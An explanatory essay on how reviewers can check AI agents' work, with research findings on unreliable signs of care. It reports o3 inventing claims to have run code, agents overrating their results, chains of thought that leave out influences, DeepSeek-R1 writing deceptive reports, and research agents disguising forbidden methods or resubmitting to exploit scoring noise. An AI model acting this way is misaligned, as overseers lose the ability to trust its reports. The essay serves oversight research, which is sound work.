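Reviewers can rarely redo all the work they check, so they look for signs that usually go with care, such as tests, caveats and an orderly plan. When a person did the work, these signs are evidence of care partly because they take effort, and someone who made that effort has probably thought about the problem. A language model has learned from a great deal of careful human writing, so it can easily produce the same signs without having taken the care.

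How well a feature indicates careful work depends on how often careless work has it too. Suppose half of all reports are careful, and a section on limitations appears in 90% of the careful ones and 30% of the careless ones. Seeing that section raises the odds that a report is careful from even to 3 to 1. If a model adds the section to 90% of its reports whether or not it checked anything, seeing it leaves the odds even. The limitations themselves may still be true and worth reading. Similarly, a reviewer learns little from the fact that an agent wrote tests, but running them can reveal a fault.

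### Work that never happened and work that went badly

In April 2025 the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have done things it couldn't do. The model had no way to run code in these conversations, but it said it had run some, in one case on a laptop. When users questioned such claims, it often defended them with more invented detail.

Programmers often mention how they got a number, so o3 may have copied that habit when it claimed to have used a laptop it didn't have. Nobody has tested this by changing the training data. Transluce also suggested other causes, including training that rewards a right answer however the model reached it, and o3 being unable to see its reasoning from earlier turns when users asked about it. Agents today can usually run code, so a false claim to have run it sounds more believable than it did from o3.

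Agents are also unreliable judges of their own work. In the August 2026 timing study, coding agents rebuilt programs without the source code, then scored their results from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 passed 65.1% and 60.5% of the hidden tests on average, and overrated themselves by about 20 points. Their self-ratings were only weakly related to how well they had rebuilt each program, so a reviewer couldn't correct the ratings by subtracting 20.

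The newer Opus 5 usually rated its own work too low, typically by more than 10 points. For two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%, it gave itself 86. High test scores and a change in how the researchers asked for the rating may explain this, rather than modesty or better self-knowledge. Opus 5 passed 96.8% of the tests on average, so it had hardly any room to overrate itself. The older agents gave their score at the end of the job, while Opus 5 answered a separate question afterwards, which may have hinted that something was wrong.

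GPT-5.6 Sol answered the same separate question and still overrated itself, sometimes giving itself a score in the mid-90s for work that earned less than 50%. Both newer agents recognised that their attempts to rebuild the programming language PHP had gone badly, but they guessed scores of about 70% when the true scores were 7% and 14.5%.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, but *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that it often leaves out factors that influenced the answer. In one experiment, researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

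Researchers also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They traced the model's internal activity and found that it relied partly on something like a lookup table for sums of about that size. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one, but left out part of what it had done. It seems to have copied the way people explain addition, although it may simply have had no access to its own workings.

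These models are old, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning that planted suggestions can make written reasoning look less faithful than it is. They also think that on hard problems, where the model needs the intermediate steps, the text is more likely to reflect what produced the answer. They object to relying on the text without further checks. Of 1,000 papers on chains of thought that they examined, 21.7% had a method or safety argument that depended on the reasoning being faithful. The share was 40% among the 35 medical papers.

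### Judging research with and without a measurement

A research proposal has no results to check, so a reviewer has to judge it from the text. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well people and models do this. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The proposals all came from the same process and had similar layouts, so a tidy layout couldn't help anyone pick out the good ones.

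At first the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, about as often as expected by chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement was 68% among the revised judgments that a researcher was strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues found that 17% of the disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal. Another 23% came from different expectations about things like how well a technique would work.

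The final benchmark has 92 pairs in which a confident researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others did about as well as chance. Each model's margin of error is roughly 10 percentage points either way.

Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it chose correctly in only about a quarter of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. The researchers told the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models' explanations suggest that they often did. When the researchers hid the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points. A weak proposal can answer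 its question directly, just as it can have other signs of quality.

The correct answers in this benchmark are a few people's opinions about experiments that nobody had run, so a model that matched those opinions perfectly might still pick research that fails.

Agents did much better when a measurement decided which idea was good. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five agents up to 48 hours to reduce a known fault in a small language model. The ten faults included deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Three to five benchmarks measured each fault, and the result on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

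share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the shares they closed, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Closing 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third earns zero, so an agent has to improve on all three to succeed.

The agents reduced all ten faults, and their top methods also beat the untrained models on benchmarks the agents had never seen. For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 safety researchers, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea every time. But the comparison favours the agents, which typically tried about 150 methods and saw how each one scored. The researchers had up to eight hours to write an idea and no chance to test or revise it.

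Anthropic's summary reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers closed 20%. The 20% is an average over the human ideas, and the best one that didn't damage the model's other abilities closed 51%.

Together, the two studies suggest that reviewers should trust AI research more when a measurement could have exposed a bad idea. But they also need to ask what the measurement covers, because a model that does well on public tests of deception may still deceive people in situations the tests leave out.

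### Copied form or deliberate deception

Suppose an agent finishes a job by writing "all tests pass" when it ran no tests. It may have added the line because reports of finished work usually include one. It may have added it to hide that the program is broken. Or it may have wrongly concluded that the tests ran and passed, perhaps because the test program crashed without an error message. A reviewer who sees only the report can't tell which happened.

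If the line is a habit, the reviewer can require the agent to attach the test output, which gives it a reason to run the tests. A deceptive agent might fake the output as well, so the reviewer of such an agent needs a log that it can't edit and some checks that it can't predict.

In *Why did my model do that?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues look for a model's motives by reading its reasoning and then changing the situation to test each possibility. In one scenario, DeepSeek-R1 had to report on a sabotaged evaluation. It gave a deceptive report in 46.9% of runs when the saboteur was an earlier copy of itself, and in 7.4% when the saboteur was a developer. The researchers concluded that R1 was trying to be consistent with what it took to be its own past behaviour. The deception was deliberate in a sense, but it came from following a precedent rather than from an independent plan.

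This method can't give a certain answer. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on the same research, acknowledges that nobody knows the true reason for a model's action, so the evidence has to come from several experiments that support the same explanation. The paper also reports that stronger models cheated strategically to get higher scores, while weaker ones did not. The same false report may therefore need a different explanation when a newer model writes it.

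Written reasoning is more useful for showing deception than for ruling it out. A few of Chen and colleagues' agents wrote down plans to disguise a forbidden method so that it would pass review. Such a plan is strong evidence of intent. But an agent that wrote down no plan may still have had one, since models often leave out what influenced them.

Reviewers also need to check work from agents they don't suspect of lying. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that safety research by AI agents could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

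### Checks that don't depend on appearance

One check is to change a single condition and run the task again, as researchers did when they moved objects in front of robot arms. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that does this automatically for language models. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program that contained this function:

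```javascript
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

Given 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers, typically giving it as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Renaming didn't change what the code did, so Gemma had been relying on what the names suggested.

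In another case, a user asked a model to convert a program to MATLAB, and the model replaced the user's data with a sine wave. It also produced sine waves for other MATLAB requests, but never for R or JavaScript. The model may have learned this from MATLAB tutorials, but the experiments don't show that.

An investigation of this kind takes 5 to 15 experiments and costs about $1 to $2. Repeating a job that takes an agent several days would cost far more. Karvonen and colleagues also tried a possible shortcut by giving another model three tools for reading the first model's internal activity, but none of them helped it predict which changes to the prompt would matter.

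Changing one condition can also miss a real cause when there are several. In another of Singh and colleagues' scenarios, a model edited a funding email for a company in Myanmar and discovered that the company's main client used its product for surveillance. The model warned the email's recipients in 65% of runs. Moving the company to Sweden lowered this only to 59%, a difference that could be chance, so anyone who stopped there would have concluded that the country didn't matter. But after the researchers removed several of the model's other reasons for speaking up, the same move lowered the rate from 19% to 3%.

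A second check, a form of the function test, is for the reviewer to put a bug in the program on purpose and see whether the agent's tests catch it. If the tests still pass, they don't check that part of the program. Each bug takes only one more test run, but the check covers only the kinds of bug the reviewer thinks of.

The function test also works on written reasoning. When the researchers removed R1's sentences about being the same model as the saboteur, its rate of deception fell from 46.9% to 33%, so those sentences were part of the cause. But a deleted step may have contributed even if the answer stays the same, because models often have more than one route to an answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12". An answer may also change only because the edited text looks unlike anything the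 model would write.

Reviewers can also ask an agent for a prediction before the result is known. Chen and colleagues made each agent describe its method in a short paper before training, and software then locked the text so that the agent couldn't rewrite its reasons afterwards. A reviewer could also ask what score the agent expects and what result would make it give up the idea. The answers take a few sentences, but a vague prediction can't be proved wrong. An agent also may not act on a failed prediction, just as the research agents ignored their own results.

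A prediction also doesn't protect against picking the luckiest of many attempts, which was the problem with the repeated training runs in Epoch AI's test. The reviewer has to retest the best-scoring attempt on fresh data, which is one reason Chen and colleagues kept a benchmark hidden from the agents.

The most direct way to check an agent's claim about what it did is to compare its report with the log. This would have exposed o3's false claim about a laptop immediately, because the conversation contained no record of any code being run. Chen and colleagues used one model to compare each agent's paper with its code before training, and another to search the full logs afterwards for cheating. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%, none of which involved the methods they reported as best. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the first version of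 their paper, reports that in 26 of these cases an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. The true number of cheating cases may be higher, since the monitor could have missed some.

Logs are often too long and obscure for a person to read properly. Arcadia Impact's *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes teams of four to six agents that produced a couple of hundred submissions in about 16 hours, written in increasingly impenetrable jargon. A researcher who knew one task well thought the run had gone smoothly, but one agent had made more than ten near-identical submissions in a row to exploit noise in the scoring. In another run, the researcher dismissed everything and missed some useful work.

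Showing the log to a separate session of the model can help. Kimi K2 Thinking had read a file containing a secret number that it was supposed to guess. It called this legitimate 80% of the time when researchers asked within the same session, but never when they showed it the full record in a separate one.

Arcadia Impact got its most useful information by copying an agent's conversation partway through a run and asking the copy what it was trying to do. One agent admitted that it was resubmitting similar work to get a lucky score, and wrote that it would have stopped much earlier if there had been no competition. An agent can lie in its answer, so the answer is most useful for deciding which part of the log to read.
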